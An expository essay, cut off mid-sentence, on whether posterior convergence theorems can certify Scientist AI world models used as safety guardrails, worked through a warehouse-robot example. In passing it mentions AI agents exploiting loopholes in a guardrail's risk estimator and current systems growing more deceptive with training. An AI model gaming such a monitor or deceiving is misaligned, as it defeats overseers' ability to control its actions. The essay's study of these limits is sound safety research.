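# Whether posterior convergence theorems can certify AI world models trained on finite data

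## World models, posteriors and what a certificate must show

A world model is a probability model that predicts events in the world, including the results of actions. Engineers have long built such models by hand for narrow purposes such as weather or flight. Under some recent proposals for AI safety, a computer would learn a model from data, broad enough to cover almost any question, and its predictions would be used to decide which actions of other AI systems to allow. The most developed of these proposals is Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system that explains its observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Its answers are probabilities, which are meant to follow Bayes'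 rule, the standard method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in.

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, beliefs updated by Bayes' rule converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. Researchers disagree about how much assurance this gives a developer with one model trained on a limited dataset.

### Two theories and four observations

A theory, written τ, is one candidate world model. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut through a busy aisle, and there are only two theories about how risky the shortcut is. Under the low-risk theory it ends in a collision one time in ten, and under the high-risk theory four times in ten. An engineer with no reason to favour either theory gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior.

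The robot makes a trial run and nothing goes wrong. A harmless run has probability 0.9 under the low-risk theory and 0.6 under the high-risk theory. The probability that a theory gives to the data is called its likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.45 and 0.30, and rescales the two products so that they add up to one: 0.60 and 0.40. That is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next run. Two more harmless runs and then a collision take it through these values:

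| Evidence so far | Low-risk theory (0.1) | High-risk theory (0.4) | Predicted chance of a collision on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 harmless run | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 2 harmless runs | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 harmless runs | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 harmless runs, 1 collision | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The last column gives the posterior predictive, the average of the two theories' collision rates weighted by their posterior probabilities. One collision outweighs three harmless runs because a collision is four times as likely under the high-risk theory as under the low-risk one, while a harmless run is only one and a half times as likely under the low-risk theory.

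Scientist AI would apply the same rule to a far larger set of theories. In the 2025 proposal, a theory is a causal model, an account of what causes what, and can be any length. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. Bengio and colleagues consider averaging over theories a safety feature because ordinary training can commit a network to one of two equally good explanations of the data, possibly the one that makes a dangerous action look harmless.

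### The language of the limit

Theorems about where the posterior ends up use a few technical terms, including i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Data are i.i.d. when every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects another. A robot's repeated runs down the same aisle in the same conditions come close to this. If the robot changes its route after each near miss, the runs are no longer close to i.i.d., because past results affect what it tries next.

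The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how quickly i.i.d. evidence distinguishes the true theory from a rival. Suppose the high-risk theory is true. Each collision then raises the log odds in its favour by ln 4, or about 1.39, and each harmless run lowers them by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Collisions happen 40% of the time, so the average gain per run is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.31. This is the KL divergence of the true theory from its rival, measured in nats. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form of this fact. With each observation, the log of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's grows on average by the KL divergence.

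If every run delivered the average gain, twenty runs would take the robot's engineers from even odds to about 500 to 1. About 22 runs would cancel a ten-bit (6.9-nat) handicap in the prior. A closer rival, such as a theory that puts the collision rate at 0.35, would take far longer to rule out. The gain against it is only about 0.005 nats per run, so reaching odds of 500 to 1 would take some 1,150 runs.

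"Almost surely" means with probability one. A theorem that holds almost surely can have exceptions, but their probability is zero, like that of a fair coin landing heads on every toss forever. If the true theory's posterior probability goes to one as the number of observations, n, goes to infinity, then for any margin, however small, there is some sample size beyond which the probability stays within that margin of one. The statement does not specify that sample size. Claims of this type, which hold in the limit of infinite data or compute and give no figure for any finite amount, are called asymptotic. Statisticians call this kind of convergence on the truth posterior consistency.

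Another condition is realizability, the assumption that the true theory, τ*, is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. The robot example relied on it implicitly, since one of the two theories had to be right. If the real collision rate were 0.25, neither theory would be true, however long the engineer kept updating. This failure of realizability is called misspecification.

### Three answers to one question

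Ask how likely the robot is to collide on its next run, and there are three different numbers that might count as the answer.

The true distribution, P*, is the unknown process that generates the data. The exact posterior, P_n, is the prior updated by Bayes' rule on the n observations, and the last column of the table shows its answer to the question. The trained predictor, Q, is the neural network that approximates P_n and that the developer deploys. A network is necessary because the exact calculation is infeasible for any rich set of theories. Even calculating the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires summing over every other way the grass could have become wet, and a general world model requires such sums for nearly every question.

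Suppose the true collision rate is 0.4 and the engineers have seen three harmless runs. The posterior P_n then gives 0.17. Suppose also that the network Q, imperfectly trained, gives 0.12. The data gap is the difference between P_n and P*, here 0.23, and the compute gap is the difference between Q and P_n, here 0.05. More observations can shrink the data gap if the prior gives the truth some weight. More or better training can shrink the compute gap without new observations, but it leaves the data gap unchanged. A badly trained network that gave 0.3 would be further from the posterior than this one but nearer to the truth.

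*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest formal statement of the Scientist AI programme so far, and it keeps the three objects strictly apart. It defines an honest predictor as one that approximates P_n without regard to the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a predictor can be wrong, since P_n itself may suffer from too little data, a poor prior or misspecification. They also state their safety result relative to P_n, and they note that their theorems leave open whether the dataset holds enough information for P_n to recognise the hazards that matter.

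### What a guardrail does

A guardrail is an algorithm that decides whether to allow a proposed action in a given context. The simplest design uses a world model to estimate the probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a deployment scheme in which the Scientist AI predictor acts as a guardrail before a consequential action goes ahead, and independent checks elsewhere in the system back it up.

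With a threshold of 0.2, the robot's guardrail would allow the shortcut if the engineers switched it on after three harmless supervised trials, when the posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.17. It would block the shortcut after the collision, when that probability is 0.26. If the high-risk theory is true, the guardrail would have allowed an action with a 40% chance of harm after the three harmless trials. Such a run of trials would not be unusual, since it has a probability of about 22% even under the high-risk theory.

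A posterior can guide a decision without averaging. The 2024 paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging is like a vote, which the member who is right may lose. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate would give a sure upper bound on the true risk, but it would also give that member a veto. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight pessimism by plausibility. One of their rules multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm probability it implies, picks the theory with the largest product, and judges the action by that theory alone. For the robot after three harmless runs, the products are 0.077 for the low-risk theory and 0.091 for the high-risk one. The rule picks the high-risk theory, whose harm probability of 0.4 exceeds the threshold, so it blocks the shortcut.

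The 2026 design instead measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, raises the log-odds of harm, so only the risk that the system itself adds counts. The system withholds the answer when the increase reaches a set level. This assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is true more often for a chatbot's reply than for an aircraft's controls in mid-flight. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

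### Four tests for a certificate

A certificate is a claim about a particular system, with assumptions and numbers that someone else can check. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach built around certificates. It has three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification. The certificate holds relative to the world model, so any error in the world model carries over into the certificate.

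The same paper gives a simple example of a quantitative safety claim. A self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and the developer concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Four questions about that claim also apply to any certificate for a world model.

A certificate needs a finite-sample guarantee, meaning a bound that holds at the actual sample size with a stated probability of error. Road testing can provide one for a car. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the developer would need about three million failure-free miles to claim with 95% confidence that the car fails at most once per million miles. An asymptotic theorem doesn't give a bound or a probability of error for any particular sample size.

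Some assumptions are easier to audit than others. An auditor can read the car's logs to see which roads it drove and in what weather. Realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among the candidates, is harder to audit because nobody knows the true theory. The constants in a bound may also be impractical to compute. The safety theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice. Verifying the proof would therefore not give an auditor a numerical bound.

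A certificate must cover the deployed system. The car's test miles may be weak evidence about next month's software. For a world model, a theorem about P_n applies to Q only if someone has also bounded the compute gap. Even Q is not quite the system people use, because the surrounding code can withhold its answers, call other tools and choose among candidate outputs.

A certificate must cover the queries that matter. A self-driving car's low failure rate over a million miles can hide a high rate on the few dangerous ones, and the mix of miles can change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so the million miles would no longer reflect current conditions. World models have a similar problem. The 2026 paper argues that confident errors become rare as training continues, but the claim is about queries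 on average, and a network with finite training may still be overconfident on unusual ones. An AI agent whose actions are screened by a guardrail has many opportunities to find those queries. The 2024 paper describes making sure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator as an open problem.

### The claim in dispute

The disputed claim is that a developer has grounds to trust a trained predictor because it approaches the exact posterior as compute grows, and the exact posterior approaches the truth as data grow. Bengio and colleagues argued the compute half in 2025. They argued that their training objective has a single best solution, which a large enough training effort will approach. Although real compute is always finite, they see this as an "asymptotic guarantee" that should still hold for superhuman systems. Dalrymple and colleagues list asymptotic guarantees,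 along with proofs and probabilistic bounds, among the forms of assurance a verifier may provide. The 2026 paper describes its accuracy claims as asymptotic in both data and compute, and leaves corrections for finite amounts of either outside its scope. Researchers disagree about whether any of this justifies trust in a particular network trained on a finite dataset, from a chosen prior, by approximate inference. One position is to treat convergence as a reason for confidence in the model at hand. Another is to discount it because no developer ever has unlimited data and compute. A third is to look instead for bounds that hold at every sample size.

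## The case for trusting the posterior because it converges

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio asked whether enough computing power would let someone design a provably safe artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI roughly as capable as a person at most tasks. He proposed an AI that keeps track of every plausible theory of the world. A developer could only approximate this ideal, but more compute and better algorithms would improve the approximation and give "greater assurances about safety".

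Theories in this scheme are computer programs of any length, and the prior gives short ones more probability. Bengio is confident that so large a class includes a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could conceive. Data then rule out all but a tiny fraction of the programs, and he calls the remaining ones plausible. The AI could refuse any action that even one plausible theory predicts would cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, the AI would then never take an action that the correct theory predicts would cause major harm. Bengio calls this "a perfectly safe way to act".

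The argument depends on the correct theory being among the plausible ones. Bengio takes this to hold by definition, because the correct theory is the best possible account of the data, but it may not hold when there is little data. After three harmless runs, the warehouse robot's engineers assign the low-risk theory a probability of 77% even if the high-risk theory is true, and a longer series of harmless runs could push the true theory's probability below any plausibility threshold. The position relies on posterior consistency theorems to show that the correct theory becomes plausible with enough data.

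### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the classic convergence result in 1949. In his setup, the true theory is drawn at random from the statistician's own prior. The statistician then sees i.i.d. observations generated from that theory and updates by Bayes' rule. Doob showed that, with probability one, the posterior concentrates on the true theory as the observations accumulate. He needed the theories to be distinct probability distributions and to satisfy a measurability condition that excludes pathological classes.

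The proof is about how the posterior probability of a theory changes over time. At even odds, the robot's engineers assign probability 0.75 to a harmless run, which would raise the probability of the low-risk theory to 0.60, and 0.25 to a collision, which would lower it to 0.20. The expected posterior is therefore 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, the same as the current probability. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between zero and one must converge. Here the limit can only be zero or one, because infinitely many i.i.d. runs would reveal the collision rate, and therefore which of the two theories is true.

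The phrase "with probability one" covers both stages of the game, including the random draw of the truth. Doob's theorem therefore gives convergence for almost every theory, where the prior determines what counts as almost every. The posterior may never converge for some theories, as long as the prior gives the whole set of them probability zero. This weakens the assurance for a developer, because nobody drew the real world from a prior, and the theorem alone does not rule out that the true theory is one of the exceptions.

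### From almost every theory to the true one

Bengio and colleagues (2024) remove this loophole by requiring the class of theories to be countable, meaning that one can put the theories in a list, possibly an endless one. The requirement is mild for a system like Scientist AI, because any theory that can be written as a finite string of text or code can go in a list ordered by length.

By Doob's theorem, the set E of theories for which convergence fails has prior probability zero. In a countable class, that probability is the sum of the prior weights of the theories in E. Since weights are non-negative, each of these must be zero, so a theory with any positive weight cannot be in E. If the prior gives the true theory positive weight, "almost every theory" therefore includes the true one, and the remaining qualification, "with probability one", refers only to randomness in the data.

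The same step fails for an uncountable class. If an engineer spreads her prior smoothly over all collision rates between zero and one, each exact rate has zero prior probability. Doob's theorem then doesn't rule out the posterior going wrong at one particular rate, which could be the true one. Bengio and colleagues note that working out which truths the posterior will converge to is then "a delicate problem".

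Proposition 3.1 of the paper assumes a countable class of distinct theories, a prior that gives positive weight to the true theory τ*, and i.i.d. observations from τ*. Under these conditions, with probability one, the posterior probability of τ* goes to one and that of every other theory goes to zero. There is therefore a sample size N from which τ* is always the most probable theory, because no rival can match it once its probability exceeds one half. N depends on the particular sequence of data, and the proposition gives no way to calculate it.

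Much of this position's appeal comes from how little the result assumes. The prior weight on the truth can be tiny, and the evidence per observation need not have finite variance. Two developers with very different priors will end up with the same posterior, provided both gave the truth some weight. The common complaint that Bayesian answers depend on a subjective starting point therefore weakens as data accumulate.

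The requirement that theories be distinct matters for safety because if two theories predict the same observations, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, however much data arrive. Bengio notes in his post that several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of observational data. The 2024 paper describes a more worrying case, in which under one theory a variable marks harm that has occurred, and under another it marks harm that someone has recorded. No data can distinguish these theories while the recording works properly. The posterior still gives both some probability, but more data of the same kind will not make it converge to a point mass on the right one.

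### The cautious theory as an upper bound

Proposition 3.3 applies this result to the 2024 paper's guardrail rule, which judges an action by the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. If h(τ) is the probability of harm that theory τ assigns to the proposed action, then under the conditions of Proposition 3.1 there is an N such that h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃) at every sample size from N onwards, which makes h(τ̃) an upper bound on the true risk.

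The proof takes one line. Let D be the data, and suppose that τ* is already the most probable theory. Then

P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*).

The first inequality holds because the true theory is at least as probable as any other, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D) gives the result.

The bound can fail before the true theory takes the lead. Suppose the high-risk theory is true and the robot makes four harmless runs in a row, which happens with probability 13%. The products are 0.083 for the low-risk theory and 0.066 for the high-risk one, so the rule picks the low-risk theory and reports an upper bound of 0.1 on a risk of 0.4. Such reversals no longer happen beyond N.

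The same N works for every action in every context, because N is the point after which the true theory always has the highest posterior probability, and that point does not depend on the action. This is probably the result's most valuable feature for a guardrail, which has to evaluate actions that never appeared in the training data. Bengio and colleagues write that a user who has seen enough i.i.d. data can "act as though the 'most cautious yet still plausible' model upper-bounds reality".

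The bound also tightens as the posterior concentrates, though not equally for all actions. If the true theory has posterior probability p, its rivals share 1 − p, so none of their products can exceed 1 − p. The rule must therefore pick the true theory once p · h(τ*) exceeds 1 − p. This happens when p passes about 0.71 for an action with a true harm probability of 0.4, but p may have to come within about a millionth of one if the true harm probability is one in a million. If an action is truly harmless, with h(τ*) = 0, any rival that gives harm some probability beats the true theory, however small the rival's posterior. The guardrail is therefore slowest to clear the safest actions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that demonstrations by a human mentor might help.

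They also tried the rule in a toy problem, the exploding bandit. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the rewards depend on a hidden ten-bit string, which gives 1,024 candidates with equal prior weight. A reward above a set limit makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail built on Proposition 3.3 was very conservative, with few explosions and little reward. The test does not meet the proposition's conditions, because the agent chooses actions based on earlier rewards, so the data are not i.i.d., and because two strings can amount to the same theory. It is somewhat reassuring that the guardrail still erred towards caution, but 25 observations in a problem with a known list of theories are weak evidence about a general world model.

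### When credible intervals become confidence intervals

Proposition 3.1 does not show whether the posterior's uncertainty before convergence is a reliable guide to actual error rates. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with a posterior probability of 95%, so its meaning depends on the prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is. Certification requires something like a confidence interval, because an auditor can rely on it without sharing the developer's prior.

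The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which Bayesian credible intervals become valid confidence intervals as the number of observations n grows. It applies to a family of theories with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The data must be i.i.d. from one member of the family, the likelihood must vary smoothly with the parameters, every parameter must affect the data, and the prior must have a positive, continuous density around the true value θ*. For large n, the posterior is then approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that best fits the data. With a single parameter, its variance is 1/(n · I(θ*)), where I, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. The estimate varies around the truth across datasets with the same variance, so a 95% credible interval covers the truth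 in about 95% of datasets.

If a robot's unknown collision rate is 0.4, the Fisher information per run is 1/(0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.2. After 1,000 runs the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.015, so the 95% interval extends roughly 0.03 on either side of the estimate. The prior also matters less as runs accumulate. Suppose one engineer starts with a uniform prior and another with a prior that has a mean of 0.2 and as much weight as ten runs. After four collisions in ten runs, their estimates are 0.42 and 0.30. After 400 collisions in 1,000 runs, they are 0.400 and 0.398.

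The theorem goes beyond Proposition 3.1 by making the reported uncertainty trustworthy and by covering a continuous range of theories. Bengio and colleagues mention it as a case where an uncountable class of theories causes no trouble. It is less clear how far the theorem applies to Scientist AI, whose theories are programs or causal models of unlimited length. Such a class has no fixed number of parameters, and a small edit to a program can change its predictions completely, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee here, though the analogy is encouraging.

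### More compute instead of more data

Doob's theorem and its relatives concern the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a rich class of theories, so the argument also relies on a neural network being able to approach it. Bengio proposes amortized inference, in which a network learns in advance to estimate the probabilities a guardrail will need, so that it can answer quickly at run time. A developer can improve the approximation with a larger network and longer training, without collecting more observations. Bengio's stated goal is for safety guarantees to "converge to an exact upper bound on risk" as compute and learning methods improve.

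Bengio sorts the network's possible errors by how dangerous they are. If the network gives a false theory substantial probability, it may block harmless actions, but the correct theory still predicts real danger. If it has the right theories with slightly wrong probabilities, the developer can measure the training error and widen the safety margin. The serious danger is giving almost no weight to a plausible theory, because the network could then assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about harm. Sampling theories from the network will not expose this error, since the missing theory will hardly ever appear. He suggests also sampling from a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the network covers every theory in the human scientific record. The network might still miss some theories, but only ones that humans had missed too. He is reassured that more compute could in principle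 drive the training errors to zero.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents convergence as a central reason to prefer Scientist AI to current systems. It describes the property that "increasing computational power reliably improves accuracy" as crucial for safety. It contrasts this with experimental evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute, and with theoretical arguments that sufficiently advanced agents are likely to become misaligned. If the paper is right, more compute would make Scientist AI safer and current systems less safe. That is a substantial argument even for someone who doubts that any particular Scientist AI would be accurate enough, because developers are going to use more compute anyway.

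The argument applies to the long-term plan, in which developers train the system from scratch on the full Bayesian objective. For the short term, the 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and using it as a guardrail, but warns that short-term steps may provide weaker safety assurances. A near-term Scientist AI guardrail could therefore be released without the convergence property that makes the long-term design attractive.

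In both versions, accuracy means closeness to P_n. After three harmless runs of a high-risk robot, perfect training would move the network's estimate from 0.12 to 0.17, but the true risk would still be 0.4.

### The accuracy argument of 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the fullest version of the argument. Its theorems and propositions follow deductively from stated premises, while the statements Bengio and colleagues label "claim" or "assumption" rest partly on informal or empirical considerations. The chain from data to an accurate predictor uses both kinds of statement.

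This setting does not require i.i.d. observations. The dataset is a sequence of statements about the world, such as measurements or records of what a named person asserted, and the theories are causal models written as programs. Three requirements play the role that the i.i.d. assumption and the prior played in Proposition 3.1.

Requirement 3.11, realizability, is that at least one causal model must be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution P*. A separate definition requires the prior to give every causal model a positive weight. Bengio and colleagues defend realizability by arguing that natural language, mathematics and code of unrestricted length are general enough that they could express every known scientific model. Their argument relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any effective procedure.

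Requirement 3.16 is that the data be informative. Formally, as n grows, the mutual information between the dataset and the causal model must approach the mutual information between everything observable and the causal model. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A dataset in which the robot drives only on dry floors would fail the requirement if theories made different predictions about wet floors.

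The posterior probability of any statement converges to some limit even without Requirement 3.16, because it is a martingale, as in Doob's theorem, whatever the dataset contains. The requirement is meant to make the limit reflect all the evidence that observation could supply. Even then, the limit, which the paper writes as P_∞, does not always settle whether a statement is true or false. Bengio and colleagues count the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, and for these the most anyone can do is infer a probability. Some causal models also remain indistinguishable, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds and one with the arrow reversed. The limit is therefore the best opinion the evidence allows, which is weaker than the point mass on the truth in Proposition 3.1.

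Under Requirement 3.32, every future variable must have a past variable with an identical causal mechanism, so that whatever can be learned from the data about past mechanisms also applies to future ones. Bengio and colleagues interpret this as the assumption that causal laws do not change with time. Without something like it, a posterior could converge on everything in the training data and still provide no reliable information about the next action.

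Requirement 3.34 fixes the training objective J, which gives the target P_n a loss of zero and every other predictor a positive loss, so P_n is the unique minimiser. Any sequence of predictors whose loss approaches zero must also converge to P_n on each query. Many objectives used in machine learning have large sets of equally good solutions, and a developer cannot tell in advance which one training will reach. A unique minimiser removes that freedom at the optimum, so a predictor there has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the world, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches the optimum.

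Assumption 4.13 supplies the missing step. Let Q_t be the predictor after t steps of training, and let λ_n be the distribution of queries that the system will receive in deployment. Bengio and colleagues assume that there is a sequence of error levels δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

λ_n{(x, y) : |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t} → 0 as t → ∞.

Under this assumption, the share of deployment queries on which the network differs from the posterior by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. The assumption is about whether training succeeds on the queries users will send, while Requirement 3.34 is about where the optimum lies. Whether real training behaves this way is an empirical question.

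Proposition 4.14, which follows in two lines, concerns confident answers that the posterior doesn't support. For a level ρ, the network fails on a query if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 where the posterior gives less than 1 − ρ, or a probability below ρ/2 where the posterior gives more than ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the robot's guardrail fails if the network puts the chance of a collision below 5% while the posterior puts it above 10%. In every failure, Q_t and P_n differ by more than ρ/2. Under Assumption 4.13, the share of failures therefore goes to zero once δ_t falls below ρ/2. The paper's name for this property is epistemic caution.

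The proof is sound, but the proposition adds little to its assumption that the network approaches the posterior on deployment queries. All the difficulty is in justifying that assumption, and the absence of unsupported confidence follows from it almost immediately. The property also compares the network only with the posterior, so if P_n is confidently wrong for lack of data, a network that is confidently wrong in the same way still counts as cautious.

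Claim 4.18 turns the approximation into a rule for decisions. Suppose that, with probability greater than 1 − β, Q is within δ of P_n on a query. If Q's answer lies between l + δ and h − δ, the posterior's answer lies between l and h with the same probability. To keep the posterior risk below 0.2 when δ = 0.05, a guardrail should allow an action only if the network's estimate is below 0.15. With the earlier figures, the network's estimate of 0.12 passes, and the posterior's 0.17 is below 0.2. The margin covers the approximation error, but the robot still takes a shortcut with a 40% chance of a collision.

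Bengio and colleagues point out that the prior and the data mathematically determine whether a statement such as "P_n puts the risk below 0.2" is true, even if nobody has the compute to work it out. A predictor can therefore be uncertain about the statement only because it lacks the compute. This lets them extend the argument from true-or-false questions to questions about probabilities, including the probabilities of things no one can observe.

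Claim 4.19 is the conclusion that the predictor is accurate, which the paper defines as approaching P_n, being epistemically cautious, and covering the intended meaning of the statements in its queries. The last condition depends on a separate assumption that the network will learn adequate natural-language semantics from enough data and compute. Bengio and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to the language skills of existing models and to the pressure on any interpretation of a statement to fit the statement's paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They recommend testing the assumption in any concrete system.

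### What the limit argument leaves open

Appendix A of the 2026 paper uses only the accuracy argument to give a baseline safety result for readers who do not accept the main safety theorem. As training continues, Q approaches P_n, so the guardrail built on Q approaches the guardrail built on P_n. If the guardrail built on P_n keeps the added risk of harm below an acceptable level throughout deployment, the one built on Q will do so in the limit.

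The baseline needs only two premises, that the network is accurate and that the ideal guardrail is adequate, but neither is trivial. Many releases that are each acceptable could add up to an unacceptable total, and Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system must check or assume that the ideal guardrail is adequate for the harm in question. They also measure the added risk using P_n, so the result would not show a hazard that the posterior fails to recognise. A smaller problem arises when the posterior risk of an answer lies exactly at the guardrail's threshold. Arbitrarily small errors in the network can then flip the decision, so the two guardrails need not agree in the limit on such queries.

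In Appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues address why anyone should trust an approximate posterior when exact inference is intractable and data are finite. They say their guarantees are explicitly asymptotic, "as is standard in learning theory", and improve with resources. To reduce errors at run time, the system can sample several explanations for a query and average over them. Margins like the one in Claim 4.18 allow for the remaining error, and the system should abstain when uncertainty is large.

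This is a reasonable engineering response, but setting the margins requires knowing how large the error is, and the paper leaves quantifying it to future work. Its appeal to learning theory is also only partly right, since much of that field consists of bounds that hold at a stated sample size. Abstention has a similar weakness, because a network that has missed an important theory may underestimate its uncertainty.

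### Treating the posterior as truth, or requiring it to converge

Convergence could support a modest conclusion or the strong one that a developer may treat the posterior as ground truth, planning on a 1% chance of harm if P_n puts it at 1%. None of the Scientist AI papers asserts the strong conclusion without conditions. Bengio and colleagues came close to it in 2024 when they advised acting as though the cautious theory bounds reality, but only after enough i.i.d. data. They also called the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic and offered the result as a template for later work. The 2025 paper uses the boldest language, describing Scientist AI as "trustworthy and safe by design", but its convergence argument is about compute. By 2026 the explicit position is that safety holds relative to the posterior, which may itself be mistaken.

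The modest conclusion is that any acceptable method must converge to the truth. If a method would fail to find the truth even with unlimited data, there seems to be little reason to rely on it with limited data. Some philosophers of probability treat convergence as a norm. They ask what a person's beliefs ought to look like after unlimited evidence, and accept only priors that would lead there. For a countable class and i.i.d. data, Proposition 3.1 makes this norm easy to satisfy, because a prior that gives every theory some weight is enough. A prior that gives a theory no weight will fail if that theory is true.

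The 2026 paper builds this condition into its definitions by requiring a positive prior weight for every causal model. Bengio and colleagues do not present it as a philosophical norm, and they want convergence to be more than a pass-or-fail test of methods. Their claim, which lies between the strong and the modest one, is that a well-trained network is a good stand-in for the posterior, that the posterior is a faithful summary of the evidence, and that a cautious guardrail can act on it. The convergence theorems support the first part if training succeeds, but they support the last only if the posterior already reflects the relevant dangers.

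The norm alone is not enough to determine whether it does. Suppose a second engineer gives the low-risk theory a prior probability of 99%, where the first gave it 50%. Both engineers' posteriors will converge to the truth if either theory is correct, so both priors satisfy the norm. After three harmless runs and a collision, the first engineer's predicted risk is 0.26 and the second's is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, the first engineer's guardrail blocks the shortcut and the second's allows it.

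## The case that a limit theorem says nothing about the dataset in hand

Convergence is a weak test, because some absurd methods pass it. In *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (2012), the statistician Charles Geyer imagines an estimator that returns the number 42 whenever it has fewer than ten billion observations and the maximum-likelihood estimate after that. A developer with one billion observations would get 42, but the estimator has the same limit as ordinary maximum likelihood, so a theorem about limits gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

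Geyer credits the underlying point to Lucien Le Cam, who did much to build the modern theory of statistical limits. Le Cam wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". In his view they can suggest approaches, but each approach must then be checked on the case at hand. A critic who applies this to Scientist AI can accept Proposition 3.1, the 2024 convergence result, and its proof, while denying that the proposition is evidence about a model trained on one particular dataset.

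### A sample size that nobody can recognise

In Proposition 3.1, the true theory has the highest posterior probability from the Nth observation onward. N depends on the prior, on which theory is true and on the whole sequence of observations, but the developer knows only the prior and the first n observations.

A developer also can't tell by watching the posterior whether the true theory has become the most probable, because that requires knowing which theory is true. Whether the posterior has settled on the true theory or temporarily on a false one, one theory has nearly all the probability and the predictions have stopped changing.

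A short argument shows how little the proposition implies about a given dataset D. Take any rival τ′ that gives D a positive likelihood, and write L(τ) for the likelihood of D under theory τ. Give the rival a prior probability of 1/2, give the truth τ* a small prior probability ε, and share out the rest among the other theories so that each gets some. The posterior odds of the rival against the truth are then

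L(τ′) / (2ε · L(τ*)).

These odds exceed 1,000 to 1 whenever ε is smaller than L(τ′) / (2,000 · L(τ*)). That threshold is above zero, so some positive ε lies below it. With such an ε, the truth has positive prior weight, as the proposition requires, yet the posterior given D favours a false theory by more than 1,000 to 1. Because the proposition covers this prior as well as sensible ones, it cannot rule out such a posterior at the sample size in hand.

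Suppose the warehouse robot has made 1,000 runs with 400 collisions, exactly the number the high-risk theory predicts. An engineer who started from even odds now favours that theory by about 10^135 to 1. A colleague who started with a probability of 10^−139 for the high-risk theory still favours the low-risk theory, by about 6,800 to 1. Both priors satisfy the proposition. The colleague will probably switch to the high-risk theory by about run 1,030, but nothing at run 1,000 shows that the change is near.

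The prior in the 2025 proposal can produce a factor of 10^139, so a defender cannot object that nobody would choose such a prior. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight, so 462 extra bits are enough. At eight bits a character, that is a line of code 58 characters long.

The problem persists even if the developer fixes the prior before seeing any data. If each observation is a yes or a no, a theory that treats every observation as a fair coin toss gives any record of n observations a probability of 2^−n. No theory can give a record a probability above one, so the data can favour the truth over the coin-toss theory by a factor of at most 2^n. If the truth is n + 10 bits longer, the coin-toss theory is still at least 1,024 times as probable, whatever the record contains. Richer observations, such as camera images, carry more bits each and raise this limit, but a long enough true theory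 will still exceed it, so no single sample size is enough for every truth in the class.

The 2026 paper's assumption about training has the same form, with training steps in place of observations, and it gives no number for any particular step.

### How much data a rare hazard needs

The log of the posterior odds grows on average by the KL divergence per observation, so we can estimate N for a truth specified in advance. Suppose the truth takes 900 more bits (about 112 characters) to write down than a simpler rival, and the two theories differ only in a context that makes up one observation in a million. For the robot, this might be a wet floor, a heavy load and a broken ceiling light at the same time. In that context the probability of harm is 0.5 under the truth and 0.01 under the rival.

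Each visit to the context favours the truth by an average of

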